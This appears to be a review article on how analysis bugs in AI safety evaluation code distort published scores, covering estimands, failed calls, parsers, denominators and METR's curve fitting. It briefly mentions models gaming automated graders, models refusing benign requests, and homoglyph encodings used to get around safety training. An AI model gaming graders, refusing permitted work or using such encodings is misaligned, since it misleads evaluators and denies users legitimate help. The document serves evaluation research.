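# Automated checks for analysis bugs in AI safety evaluation code

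## From model transcripts to a published number: where analysis bugs arise

An AI safety evaluation tests how a model behaves when harm is possible, such as whether it refuses to explain how to build a weapon or flatters a user who is wrong. The evaluators send the model hundreds or thousands of prompts, store the responses, and use code to reduce them to a few numbers for a report, such as a refusal rate or a difference between two models. An analysis bug is a fault in the code between the model's raw output and the published result that makes the result wrong, such as counting blank responses as refusals. A fault that crashes the program may take an afternoon to fix, but a silent error is worse because it raises no warning and produces a plausible number, such as a refusal rate of 80% when the correct rate is 70%.

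Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions, each with a scoring rule) and wrote the score of a model $m$ on a benchmark $b$ as a chain of nested functions:

$$S_b(m) = A_b(E_b(I_b(m, P_b(D_b))))$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $P$ the rule that turns a question into a prompt, $I$ the procedure for getting a response, $E$ extraction and scoring, and $A$ aggregation. Each function works on the output of the one inside it, so the outer steps treat an inner step's faulty output as ordinary input, and the final score doesn't show that anything went wrong.

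### A running example

Evaluators send the same 200 harmful prompts to two models, A and B. Because a model's answers vary between runs, they send each prompt five times, which makes 1,000 calls per model. Model A refuses 700 times and complies 200 times. The other 100 calls return an API error instead of an answer. The evaluators want to publish A's refusal rate and say whether it differs from B's.

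These records can give three different refusal rates. Dividing the 700 refusals by all 1,000 calls gives 70%, and dividing them by the 900 calls that produced an answer gives 77.8%. Code that counts everything except compliance as a refusal gives 80%.

Nobody can tell which figure is right without a stated estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to learn, defined apart from any method of computing it. "The share of Model A's answers to these 200 prompts that are refusals, when the call succeeds" is an estimand. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, ask researchers to state the estimand of every quantitative study in terms that do not depend on a statistical model. The estimator is the procedure, here the code, that computes a value for the estimand from data, in this case by dividing refusals by the sum of refusals and compliances. The resulting number is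 called the estimate in the clinical trial guidance of the FDA, the US drug regulator, which uses the same vocabulary. For the estimand above, 77.8% is correct and 80% results from a bug.

### The steps in order

Bugs can first arise in the model call. SecEval, one of the benchmarks in the audit by Berriche and colleagues, limited the model's output to five tokens (word fragments), but the service hosting OpenAI's GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The scoring code then searched the error messages for answer letters, found a few by accident, and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With the limit raised to 16, the model scored 81.4%. A near-zero score for a strong model looks suspicious, but the score would not if the same fault affected only a tenth of the calls, as with Model A.

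Some faults at this step corrupt the raw output before it is analyzed, so they are not strictly analysis bugs. *Ekka* (2026) classifies 70 issues in the software that runs language models, including cases where the text looked valid but benchmark performance had dropped. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that its own scripts had put a second start-of-text marker in front of prompts to some models. Removing the extra marker raised one small model's F1 score for judging code (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) from 0.354 to 0.580, and the researchers dropped that model from the evidence for one of their claims.

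The program then stores a transcript, which later steps treat as a record of what the model did. This assumption failed on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by calling tools). In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined HAL's records for a test in which the agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer. To grade an episode, the grader replays the reference solution in the same environment the agent used, and the environment adds those actions to the agent's list. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools, yet the record contained the complete correct sequence of actions.

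Next, code has to find the answer in the response. When the scorer cannot extract an answer, the result is a parse failure, which can be counted. A false match, where the scorer extracts the wrong text, is harder to notice. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) describes a fallback rule that accepted any standalone capital letter as the answer to a multiple-choice question. In a response that began "I can determine that", the rule took the pronoun "I" as the answer. One agent framework tended to elicit long responses and another single letters, so the bug affected them differently, and the gap between them was 48 percentage points. Restricting the rule to plausible option letters shrank the gap to 15.

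The scorer is the code or judge model that turns one response into a verdict such as "refused" or "complied". The crudest scorers look for the phrase "I can't help". A scorer can fail to run. In HAL's airline test, the grader runs only when an episode formally ends, and HAL's general-purpose agent often closed the conversation in a way that did not count as an ending. Liu found that only 51% of the agent's episodes were graded and that HAL stored the rest as failures. On tasks involving the airline's database, the agent trailed a competitor built for the benchmark by 13 points. Grading the missing episodes under the benchmark's own rule raised the agent's accuracy from 0.30 to 0.43 and closed the gap. HAL's maintainers reproduced the error on their own archive. In a refusal test, the mistake would more likely make the model look safer than it is, because a broken run produces no harmful text.

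Exclusion rules determine which records count toward a score. In one task that Berriche and colleagues audited, the code dropped unparseable answers from the denominator. The model Gemma-4 gave two parseable answers out of 1,000, both correct, so it scored 100%. Its score over all 1,000 questions was 0.2%.

Evaluation software has default rules for which samples count towards a score. Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), stops the whole run at the first failed sample unless evaluators set it to continue, according to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*. If they do, failed samples drop out of the denominator, though a further option scores them on whatever the model had produced before the failure. Inspect does not treat a block by a provider's content filter as an error. It passes whatever text exists to the scorer, which matters when every prompt is harmful. UK AISI's *Scoring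 Policy* gives an example with one correct answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict from a judge model, for which Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5. All of these defaults are defensible, but evaluators need to know which one applied to know the denominator of their score.

Readers usually cannot find out either. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) inspected 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models and found none that reports the number of failed or skipped runs beside the headline score. Of the scored entries in their audit, 11 included failures in the score and 31 dropped them without a visible count, as most of this software would do with Model A's 100 failed calls.

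Aggregation combines the individual verdicts and measurements into totals. HAL's cost column added the usage logged for a wrapper call to the usage logged for the call nested inside it, so it counted the same response twice. Liu found that the total was exactly doubled in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run was listed at $149.98 but had cost $74.99, and both are believable prices. Aggregation can also distort refusal rates. If the code averages within each prompt and then across prompts, a prompt with one surviving response counts as much as a prompt with five, so Model A's rate depends on which prompts had failed calls.

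The next step is to compute a confidence interval or run a statistical test. Model A's 1,000 responses come from 200 prompts, and the five responses to each prompt resemble each other. Because of this clustering, a formula that assumes 1,000 independent observations will usually give an interval that is too narrow. The judge model adds more uncertainty. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) accounted for variation due to the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions, and found that the usual standard errors in safety and ideology applications were 53 to 70% too small, so the intervals should have been roughly two to three times as wide.

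Evaluators also produce more false findings at this step when they make many comparisons and judge each as if it were the only one, a problem called multiplicity. If they compare Models A and B on 20 categories of harm at the usual 5% threshold, they should expect one "significant" difference even if the models are identical.

Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches a step that should not have it, such as training, tuning or selection. It can happen at almost any stage. For example, an evaluator who tries several lists of refusal phrases on the 1,000 responses and keeps the one that best separates A from B has used the test data to choose the scorer. HAL's maintainers withdrew one agent's results after finding benchmark tasks among the worked examples in the agent's instructions.

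Errors can also enter at the last step, when the results are put into figures and text. A chart in OpenAI's launch video for GPT-5 labelled the model's rate of deception in coding tasks as 50%. The company later posted a corrected chart with 16.5%. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* points out that 16.5% fits the height of the bar in the original chart. Apparently the data behind the bar were fine and somebody had mislabelled it.

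Several of these faults come from how components interact, even though each component works as its author intended. For example, it is reasonable to grade an episode when it ends, and for an agent to finish with a closing message. Liu concludes that someone reviewing any single component would probably have approved it.

### Bugs, choices, bad questions and fraud

A wrong or misleading number can have causes other than analysis bugs, and these need different remedies. A test question may be ambiguously worded or have a wrong answer key, and correct code will reproduce the flaw. Among 998 questions where most models' answers differed from the key, Berriche and colleagues confirmed that the key was wrong for 238.

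A debatable modelling choice is one that competent people could make either way. Gringras ran Google's Gemini both directly and inside ReAct, a wrapper that has the model alternate reasoning with actions. ReAct lowers Gemini's measured safety by 1.6 points when parse failures count as unsafe responses, but raises it by 0.6 points when they are excluded. Neither option is a bug as long as the report states which one the code applied. It is a bug if the evaluators write that they excluded Model A's failed calls but the code counted them as refusals.

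A model can also cheat. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, distinguishes solution contamination, where the model gets information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the automated scoring. Grader gaming can overlap with analysis bugs, since a scorer that a model can exploit may also misjudge honest responses. But gaming is visible in what the model did, while an analysis bug would corrupt the result even if the model behaved well.

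Fraud differs from analysis bugs and debatable choices in intent, which readers cannot determine from the published number alone. The September 2024 US rule on research misconduct covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism and "does not include honest error or differences of opinion" (quoted in Report on Research Compliance, 2024). In these terms, analysis bugs are honest error and debatable choices are differences of opinion.

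### Why ordinary software testing falls short

A programmer normally tests a function by running it on inputs whose correct output is already known. This is easy for a function that recognises leap years, because we know that 2024 is one and 2023 is not. For most real programs, the correct outputs are unknown and laborious to work out by hand, which software engineers call the oracle problem (*LLM-Based Test Oracles*, 2026). The problem is severe in scientific code, because scientists often write a program to find an answer that nobody has. In the review *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), 30% of the primary studies reported the oracle problem as an obstacle.

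Evaluation code, like other scientific code, computes a value that nobody knows in advance, so its bugs can be hard to spot from the output. A broken sorting program produces a list that is visibly out of order, but a refusal rate of 80% looks as plausible as one of 70%. A wrong number can even look like a discovery. HAL's 13-point gap had a sensible interpretation, that a general-purpose agent is at a disadvantage on a specialised task, and a reader who accepted it would have little reason to check for ungraded episodes.

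When the correct score is unknown, the closest substitute is someone else's result. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the checks behind a public collection of more than 70 evaluations. Contributors write unit tests (small tests of single functions) for custom scorers, reviewers read logs by hand, and the team runs leading models on part of each dataset to check that the scores are within 5% of the original ones. Larger deviations are fairly common, often because the original researchers did not publish settings such as the sampling temperature, so a mismatch does not by itself indicate a bug. A bug can also go unnoticed when the scores match, since an error of three points would fall within the 5% range. This comparison is not possible for a new evaluation or a new model, because there is no earlier result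 to match.

### The defences in brief

Evaluators can write down the estimand before the code is written, so that every later check can compare the code against it. They can read raw responses alongside the scorer's verdicts. They can also keep test data out of every tuning or selection step, and use statistical methods that account for clustering and multiple comparisons.

Other defences belong in the program itself. An assertion stops the program if a condition is false, such as the condition that Model A's refusals, compliances and failed calls add up to 1,000. A metamorphic test changes the input in a way that has a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect. For example, duplicating every response must not change the refusal rate. A type is a label on data that restricts which operations accept it, so a function that counts refusals will not accept a value with the type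 "failed call". Static analysis inspects the code for faults without running it.

The remaining defences are independent reimplementation and review by a language model. In an independent reimplementation, another programmer writes the analysis again from the specification without seeing the first version, and the two programmers compare results. A language model can also review the code and list suspected faults. Researchers can measure how often any of these checks works by inserting planted bugs, which are deliberate faults, and counting how many the check finds.

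## Stating the quantity to be estimated

A programmer needs a written estimand to choose among Model A's three possible refusal rates. The fullest guidance on writing one is the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline for drug trials from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and manufacturers agree on common rules. Under the addendum, researchers first state the trial's objective, then define the estimand, and only then choose an estimator. Evaluators can easily work in the reverse order, publishing the accuracy their software prints as though it were the quantity they had set out to measure.

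### The parts of an estimand

ICH builds an estimand from four attributes: the treatments, the patient population, the variable recorded for each patient, and the summary of that variable across the population. Researchers must also say how they will handle intercurrent events, which are events after the start of treatment that change what a measurement means or prevent it from existing. Examples include a patient stopping the drug or dying.

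In an evaluation, prompts take the place of patients. The treatment is a model with its settings, including the system prompt, the temperature, the output limit and any wrapper around the model. The variable is the outcome, such as "complied", and the intercurrent events are failures such as a blocked call. The summary measure might be a proportion, and the comparison might be the difference between Models A and B. If the evaluators don't specify one of these parts, the programmer has to choose it, often by accepting a software default.

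In *What Is Your Estimand?*, Lundberg and colleagues distinguish the theoretical estimand, the quantity researchers care about, from the empirical estimand, which they can compute from observable data. For Model A, the theoretical estimand might be how often it would help people who ask for dangerous instructions. The empirical estimand is the share of its answers to these 200 prompts that comply. To estimate the first from the second, the evaluators have to assume that the prompts resemble real requests. Checking the code can only show whether it computes the empirical estimand correctly, so a program without bugs can still give a poor estimate of the theoretical one.

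Even in drug trials, the framework leaves room for dispute. In *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, Fletcher, Wright and colleagues (2025) listed topics in the framework that still needed clarification six years after its adoption.

### Failed calls

Suppose the evaluators want to publish Model A's compliance rate. Counting its 100 API errors as non-compliance gives 200 compliances out of 1,000 calls, or 20%. Excluding them gives 200 out of 900, or 22.2%.

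The choice depends on why the calls failed. ICH distinguishes intercurrent events from missing data, which would have been meaningful for the estimand but were not collected. The outcomes are missing if the evaluators' own network dropped the calls. But if the provider's content filter blocked them, a real user would also be blocked and get no help. Evaluators who want to know how the deployed system behaves can then count the block as part of the outcome, just as a trial may count a patient who stops a drug because of its toxicity as a treatment failure. ICH calls this a composite strategy, and under it 20% is correct.

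Now suppose that the network was at fault and that the estimand is how often Model A would comply if every call went through. Nobody observed what the model would have done in the 100 failed calls. With $c$ compliances, $r$ refusals and $f$ failures, the compliance rate $\theta$ across all 1,000 calls must lie between two bounds:

$$\frac{c}{c+r+f} \le \theta \le \frac{c+f}{c+r+f}$$

Model A's compliance rate is 20% if the model would have complied in none of the failed calls, and 30% if it would have complied in all of them. The 22.2% figure assumes that it would have complied in the failed calls as often as in the others. That is reasonable if the network failed at random, but less so if long responses time out more often, because instructions for making a weapon are longer than a refusal.

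The bounds matter most in a comparison. If Model B had no failed calls and complied 25% of the time, excluding A's failed calls would make A look safer by 2.8 points, but A's bounds run from 5 points below B's rate to 5 points above it.

Excluding failed calls from both models creates another problem, because A and B may have failed on different prompts. ICH warns against the equivalent comparison in clinical trials, since the patients who drop out often differ between drugs. Researchers usually cannot observe how the same patient would have fared on both drugs, but evaluators can send every prompt to both models. They can then compare the models only on prompts that both answered, as long as they state that this narrows the population of prompts.

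When an agent crashes halfway through a task, evaluators may want to count only what it did before the crash. This resembles ICH's "while on treatment" strategy, and Inspect's option to score partial output does much the same. All of these choices require a log that gives the reason for each failure. If the log records only "error", evaluators cannot tell whether a content filter or a dropped connection caused the failure.

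### Parse failures

Parse failures raise the same question, although in their case the model did respond. Gringras reported the multiple-choice results in two ways, with names taken from clinical trials. The intention-to-treat analysis counts parse failures as unsafe responses, and the per-protocol analysis leaves them out. Simple arithmetic explains why the choice reverses the sign of ReAct's effect on Gemini. If a fraction $f$ of responses are parse failures and a share $s$ of the readable ones are safe, then

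$$S_{\text{ITT}} = (1-f)\,s, \qquad S_{\text{PP}} = s$$

When Gemini answered directly, 1.0% of its responses were unreadable and 94.4% of the rest were safe, so the intention-to-treat rate was 93.5%. Inside ReAct, 3.4% were unreadable and 95.0% of the rest were safe, so the rate was 91.8%. The rate was lower inside ReAct because more responses were unreadable, even though a slightly larger share of the readable ones were safe.

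The same thing happened with map-reduce, a wrapper that splits a question into parts, has separate calls answer them, and combines the results.

| Model and wrapper | Parse failures, direct | Parse failures, wrapped | Change in safety, failures unsafe | Change in safety, failures excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, ReAct | 1.0% | 3.4% | −1.6 points | +0.6 points |
| Opus 4.6, map-reduce | 0.3% | 5.7% | −14.7 points | −10.7 points |
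| DeepSeek V3.2, map-reduce | 3.2% | 1.1% | −23.1 points | −25.0 points |

Counting parse failures as unsafe is the cautious choice when estimating a single model's safety rate, but in a comparison it can shift the result in either direction. It makes map-reduce look worse for Opus, which had more parse failures with the wrapper, and better for DeepSeek, which had fewer. The overall finding on map-reduce holds under both treatments of parse failures. Gringras ran 18 versions of the main analysis, half with each treatment, and map-reduce lowered measured safety in all 18.

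Gringras also accounts for every missing record. Of 62,808 records, the analysis excluded 625 empty responses, 5 that the judge model could not score, 2,000 from the wrong version of Gemini and 66 with the wrong prompt, leaving 60,112. A single total would have hidden how the analysis treated responses without an answer. Of the empty responses, 519 had hit the output limit. A multiple-choice response that used up its limit without producing any text was therefore dropped, while one that produced text with no readable answer counted as unsafe. Both rules are defensible, but a programmer told only to "exclude failures" would probably not have written both.

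### Denominators

A metric's name rarely specifies its denominator. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) lists six corrections to the scoring code for an agent that answers business questions by querying a database, three of which fixed denominator errors. In about half of the benchmark's tasks, the agent should ask for clarification, abstain or refuse instead of answering.

One of the metrics was the false success rate, the share of the agent's answers that are wrong. The code had divided by the number of tasks instead of the number of answers. In the final test, after the correction, the agent gave 37 answers to 80 tasks and 13 of them were wrong, a rate of 35.1%. The old denominator would have given 16.3%. The baseline, a larger model, answered more often, so its rate would have fallen less, from 75.4% to 61.3%. Because the error favours whichever system declines more often,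 the agent's rate would have looked like about a quarter of the baseline's, when it was nearly half.

The second error was in the cost per correct answer. The code divided total cost by all successes, including correct refusals. One small baseline model gave no correct answers, so its cost per correct answer is undefined, but the old formula would have put it at $0.0046. The third error was that a measure of whether the agent's confidence matched its accuracy included tasks the agent had not answered.

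Lee describes each wrong denominator as a plausible reading of an underspecified name. The remedy was to define every metric as a formula over named sets. If $A$ is the set of tasks the agent answered and $Q$ the set of tasks that have an answer, then

$$\text{false success rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers in } A}{|A|}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|A \cap Q|}{|Q|}$$

Dividing the number of wrong answers by the total number of tasks can be valid. Lee uses this quantity, under a different name, to compare two systems task by task, because that comparison needs a value for every task.

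### Outcomes that do not match their names

Evaluators can specify the denominator and the failures correctly and still measure the wrong thing. Gringras preregistered the study, publishing a plan before collecting the data. The plan included 500 questions meant to test sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. But the questions came from the section on models' self-awareness in a collection of test questions published by Anthropic, and they tested factual recall, such as whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism. Gringras noticed the mistake, registered another 500 questions in which a user expresses an opinion, and kept the original set as a control with no safety content.

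The scores alone would not have exposed the mix-up. Without a wrapper, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 49.2% on the factual questions and 49.0% on the real sycophancy questions. Under map-reduce, its score rose to 60.0% on the factual questions and fell to 32.2% on the sycophancy questions. If the factual questions had kept their original sycophancy label, the study would have reported that map-reduce makes Opus less sycophantic, when the real test showed the opposite.

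In Lundberg and colleagues' terms, the mistake lay between the theoretical and the empirical estimand, so comparing the code with the plan could not have revealed it. Reading ten of the questions would have been enough to find it. A specification should therefore include a few example prompts next to the name of what they measure.

### The missing benign arm

A program that answers every message with "I can't help" gets a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful prompts. To detect this, evaluators need a benign arm, a matching set of harmless requests that the model should answer.

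Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, measured how much difference this makes. They gave four small open models 100 harmful requests and 100 benign requests on the same themes. They sent each request in plain text and again with its letters replaced by lookalike characters, called homoglyphs, inside a template that told the model about the encoding. Attackers use such encodings to get around safety training. The researchers then computed the harm gap, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on benign ones:

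$$\Delta = r_{\text{harmful}} - r_{\text{benign}}$$

| Model | Text | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | plain | 0.92 | 0.10 | +0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | homoglyphs | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | plain | 0.92 | 0.11 | +0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | homoglyphs | 0.91 | 0.30 | +0.61 |

Llama refused the benign requests as often as the encoded harmful ones, so its refusals did not depend on whether a request was harmful, whereas Qwen's still largely did. The refusal rate on the encoded harmful requests alone does not show this difference, and it makes Llama look a little safer than Qwen.

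The template also affected refusals. In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues put ordinary, unencoded text inside it. Llama's refusals of benign requests rose from 10% to 83%, while Qwen's rose from 11% to 12%. A specification that gives the encoding but not the template's wording would leave out most of what drove Llama's result.

Leaving out the benign arm can also hide an improvement. Zhang and colleagues followed one model, Tülu 3, through three stages of its published training. Its refusal rate on encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a drop that could be chance but that an evaluator might read as a slight loss of safety. Over the same stages, its harm gap rose from +0.20 to +0.46 because it refused fewer benign requests.

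Whether an evaluation needs a benign arm depends on what it is meant to estimate. Harmful prompts are enough to measure how often an attacker gets help. Few legitimate users write in homoglyphs, so refusing all such text might be sensible. Zhang and colleagues take no position on that, but they need the benign arm because they want to know whether the model recognises harm. Their evidence comes from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and mostly from one encoding. With a second encoding, bold mathematical letters, Llama's gap was +0.18 instead of zero.

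The same researchers list twelve defects in their own and others' measurements, six of which made models look safer than they were. In one, the code stored "false" when it had not measured whether the model could decode a message, so a missing measurement looked like an inability to decode. Zhang and colleagues argue that errors in this direction are easy to miss, because nobody has a reason to look for a bug when no attack succeeded. This is a good reason to be wary of counting Model A's failed calls as non-compliance by default.

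### METR's time horizons

Some estimands cannot be computed by counting. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a 50% time horizon for each model: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR has about 230 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours, and each model typically attempts each task eight times. To find the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability of success on a task of length $t$ as

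$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any other success rate $p$, including 80%:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad t_{0.8} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

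For example, a model with $h$ of four hours and $\beta$ of 1 has an 80% horizon of one hour.

METR's stated method was to choose the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most probable. In symbols, this means maximising the log-likelihood

$$L = \sum_t w_t\big(S_t \log p_t + (1-S_t)\log(1-p_t)\big)$$

where $S_t$ is the model's success rate on task $t$, and the weight $w_t$ keeps large families of similar tasks from dominating. Until 3 March 2026, however, the code maximised something else:

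$$C \cdot L - \beta^2, \qquad C = 10$$

The extra term is a form of regularization, a penalty meant to stop a model from fitting noise. It pulled $\beta$ towards zero, which made every curve slightly flatter than the data warranted. METR calls the term a mistake. Removing its effect lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

The penalty raised strong models' 50% horizons and lowered weak models' because of where their curves cross 50%. It acts only on the steepness, so the fitted curve still has to match the model's average success rate across the tasks. When the curve flattens, it therefore pivots around a point somewhere in the middle of the task lengths. Suppose this point is at one hour. A strong model that succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks crosses 50% at four hours if $\beta$ is 1, and at about 4 hours 40 minutes if the penalty reduces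 $\beta$ to 0.9. For a weak model that succeeds on 20% of one-hour tasks, the same change moves the crossing from 15 minutes to about 13 minutes. The penalty also lowered 80% horizons in general, since a flatter curve drops below 80% sooner.

The error was hard to see in the published numbers because METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, and a 20% change is well within that range. Running the code on simulated results with a known horizon would have revealed the penalty. METR has since raised $C$ to 100,000, which leaves the penalty in the code but makes it negligible.

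#### Defensible alternatives

After the correction, METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve, because the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, which real models sometimes fail. A few such failures can flatten the whole curve. To show this, METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, then its top-scoring model, and changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. This only improved the results, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

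One alternative caps the predicted success rate at 99.5%, another gives all models the same steepness, and a third uses a Weibull curve from survival analysis, which Gus Hamilton had also looked into fitting to METR's data. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

These defensible choices can change the result more than the bug did, so the size of a change does not show whether it comes from a mistake. The penalty with $C = 10$ was a mistake because METR had no good reason to pull $\beta$ towards zero, and because the model METR described did not include the penalty. Regularization itself was not the problem. Giving all models the same steepness is an extreme form of regularization, since it pulls each $\beta$ all the way to a common value, and this version predicted results on held-out families of tasks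 better than any other.

ICH would call most of these refits sensitivity analyses, because they keep the estimand fixed and vary the assumptions behind the estimator. METR also tested the assumption that its task lengths are accurate. The lengths are noisy, and a rough correction for the noise lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25 to 40%, though METR warns against relying on those figures. Excluding publicly available tasks lowered the horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, but this exclusion changes the estimand because it changes the population of tasks.

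METR could compare these curves only because the horizon is defined independently of them, as the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This shows the practical use of Lundberg and colleagues' rule that an estimand should not depend on a statistical model. If METR had defined the horizon as "the value of $h$ in the logistic fit", nobody could have said that failures on short tasks distort it.

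### A specification to check code against

ICH wants researchers to fix the method of analysis in advance, in enough detail for a third party to replicate it exactly. It also expects them to record any later change to the estimand as an amendment. After changing a scoring rule, Lee similarly kept the old one under a new name so that earlier figures still made sense.

The template below is filled in for the running example, assuming that all 100 of Model A's failed calls were network errors. The last column lists what a reviewer should look for in the code or its output.

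| Part | Entry | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Model A helps with harmful requests less often than Model B | The report's headline makes this claim and no broader one |
| Prompts | 200 harmful prompts and 200 benign ones on the same topics, with file versions and ten examples of each | The code loads these files, and each contains 200 distinct prompts |
| Model and settings | Exact model version, system prompt, template, wrapper, temperature and output limit; five calls per prompt | Every stored record has these settings |
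| Outcome | "Complied" if the response gives usable help with the request, otherwise "refused" | The scorer can also return "unreadable", and never turns it into a refusal |
| Failures | Network errors are missing; content-filter blocks count as not complied; a person reads and labels unreadable responses | Each failure has a recorded reason, and all categories add up to 1,000 harmful-prompt calls |
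| Summary measure | Compliances divided by all calls that are not missing, pooled across the harmful prompts | For Model A, 200/900 = 22.2% |
| Fitted model | None; otherwise the full formula that the code maximises, with any penalty | The formula in the code matches, including the library's default settings |
| Comparison | A's compliance rate minus B's, on harmful prompts that both models answered at least once; the harm gap for each model | The code applies the same list of prompts to both models |
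| Sensitivity analysis | Count all missing calls as complied, then none | For Model A, 30% and 20% |

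## Checking parsers and scorers

Even when a specification defines "complied" precisely, the published rate also depends on the scorer and the parser (the code that finds the answer in each response). *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), a study of evaluation harnesses (the software that runs evaluations), found that 43.3% of issues involving algorithmic errors arose in scoring individual responses.

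### How code extracts an answer

The strictest method is exact match, which accepts "B" and rejects "The answer is B". A regular expression describes a pattern of text to look for, such as a capital letter after "The answer is". It allows some variation, but a response may contain several matches, and the programmer has to decide whether to keep the first or the last. A judge model reads the whole response and grades it according to written instructions. It can handle free-form answers, but its errors are harder to predict.

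When a parser finds nothing, the code applies a fallback rule. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, read the scoring code of eight multiple-choice benchmarks for models that take images as well as text. They found five ways of handling a response the parser cannot read:

| Fallback | Benchmarks | Result when the response contains no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the option with the closest spelling | MMAD, OmniMedVQA, PMC-VQA | Depends on how the options are worded |
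| Pick an option at random | MMMU, ScienceQA | Correct one time in *k*, with *k* options |
| Assume "yes" | POPE | Correct whenever "yes" is |
| Ask a language model to extract the answer, then pick the closest spelling | MathVista | The last step can still give credit |
| Count the response as wrong | MathVision | No credit |

The MMAD benchmark includes questions about whether an industrial part is defective. One model replied, "The object is a nail." The scorer compared the spelling of this reply with "Yes" and "No", with no minimum similarity, and chose "Yes". That was the correct answer, so the model got credit without answering the question. Counting responses the scorer can't parse as wrong prevents this, but it also penalises a model that writes "No." instead of the letter for "No".

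### The letter "I"

Gringras's code misread the pronoun "I" as an answer because of a fallback of this kind, the pattern `\b([A-Z])\b`. The test consisted of factual questions about AI with lettered options. Responses averaged 765 characters in the OpenAI Agents SDK and a single letter in CrewAI, the other agent framework. Because "I" was not an option, the code marked a misread response wrong even if the model went on to choose the correct letter.

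The bug caused errors of 32 to 41 percentage points, enough to distort the ranking of the frameworks. A 15-point gap remained after the fix, which Gringras attributes to formatting. The repaired pattern accepts only the letters A to E, so it could still misread a sentence that starts with the article "A". A parser that checks each letter against that question's options is safer. The study's main parser did this, so the bug did not affect the main results.

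Gringras found a second fault in the same part of the project. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, stores its answer options in a separate field from the question, and the data loader for the agent frameworks left the options out. One of them is "unknown", which is the unbiased choice when the question doesn't give enough information. Because the models weren't shown this option, they chose it 0% of the time in all three frameworks tested, which made the frameworks seem to make models far more biased.

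Both results had plausible explanations. Reading the exact prompts and responses next to their scores revealed the parser bug, but rerunning the main analysis with different choices did not.

Even a parser that accepts only valid options can pick one that isn't the model's final answer. Llama 4 tends to reason at length and may mention several options before answering. When Gringras took the last valid answer in each response instead of the first, Llama 4's accuracy on BBQ rose from 76.7% to 93.0%. The change did not materially affect the other models' results.

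### Rescoring identical outputs

Hasan and Lwowski measured the effect of the scoring rule by storing one response per question from each of five small open models and scoring the same text under different rules. On MMAD's 1,670 questions, Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% with the closest-spelling fallback and 44.4% when unreadable responses counted as wrong. Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1% and 52.2% under the same two rules. The other three models always gave a clean letter, so their scores did not change. A developer who tested a scorer only on models like these would miss the problem.

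People read 110 of the responses that MMAD's parser could not handle, without seeing the correct answers or the scorers' verdicts. The models had committed to an option in only 23% of these responses, yet the closest-spelling rule marked 72% correct. Counting them all as wrong was also a mistake, because 17% gave the correct answer in words.

The scorer for PMC-VQA, a medical benchmark, applies the closest-spelling rule to every response, even when its parser has already found a letter. For Llama, the rule added 2 points where the parser had failed and removed 21 where it had succeeded, a net loss of 19. It replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 153 of 600 questions. For Pixtral, the rule produced a net gain of about 7.5 points. The paper's summary incorrectly describes one scorer as adding 22 points to one model and taking 19 from another. Both figures are for Llama, and they come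 from two benchmarks with different scorers. The PMC-VQA results support the weaker claim that one scorer can raise one model's score and lower another's.

The largest effect came from ScienceQA's regular expression, which accepts "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B)." Llama used the bracketed form in 460 of its 507 parse failures, and the scorer replaced each of these answers with a random guess. When Hasan and Lwowski accepted both forms and counted the remaining failures as wrong, Llama's accuracy rose by 29.5 points, from 44.8% to 74.3%, and it moved from last place to fourth.

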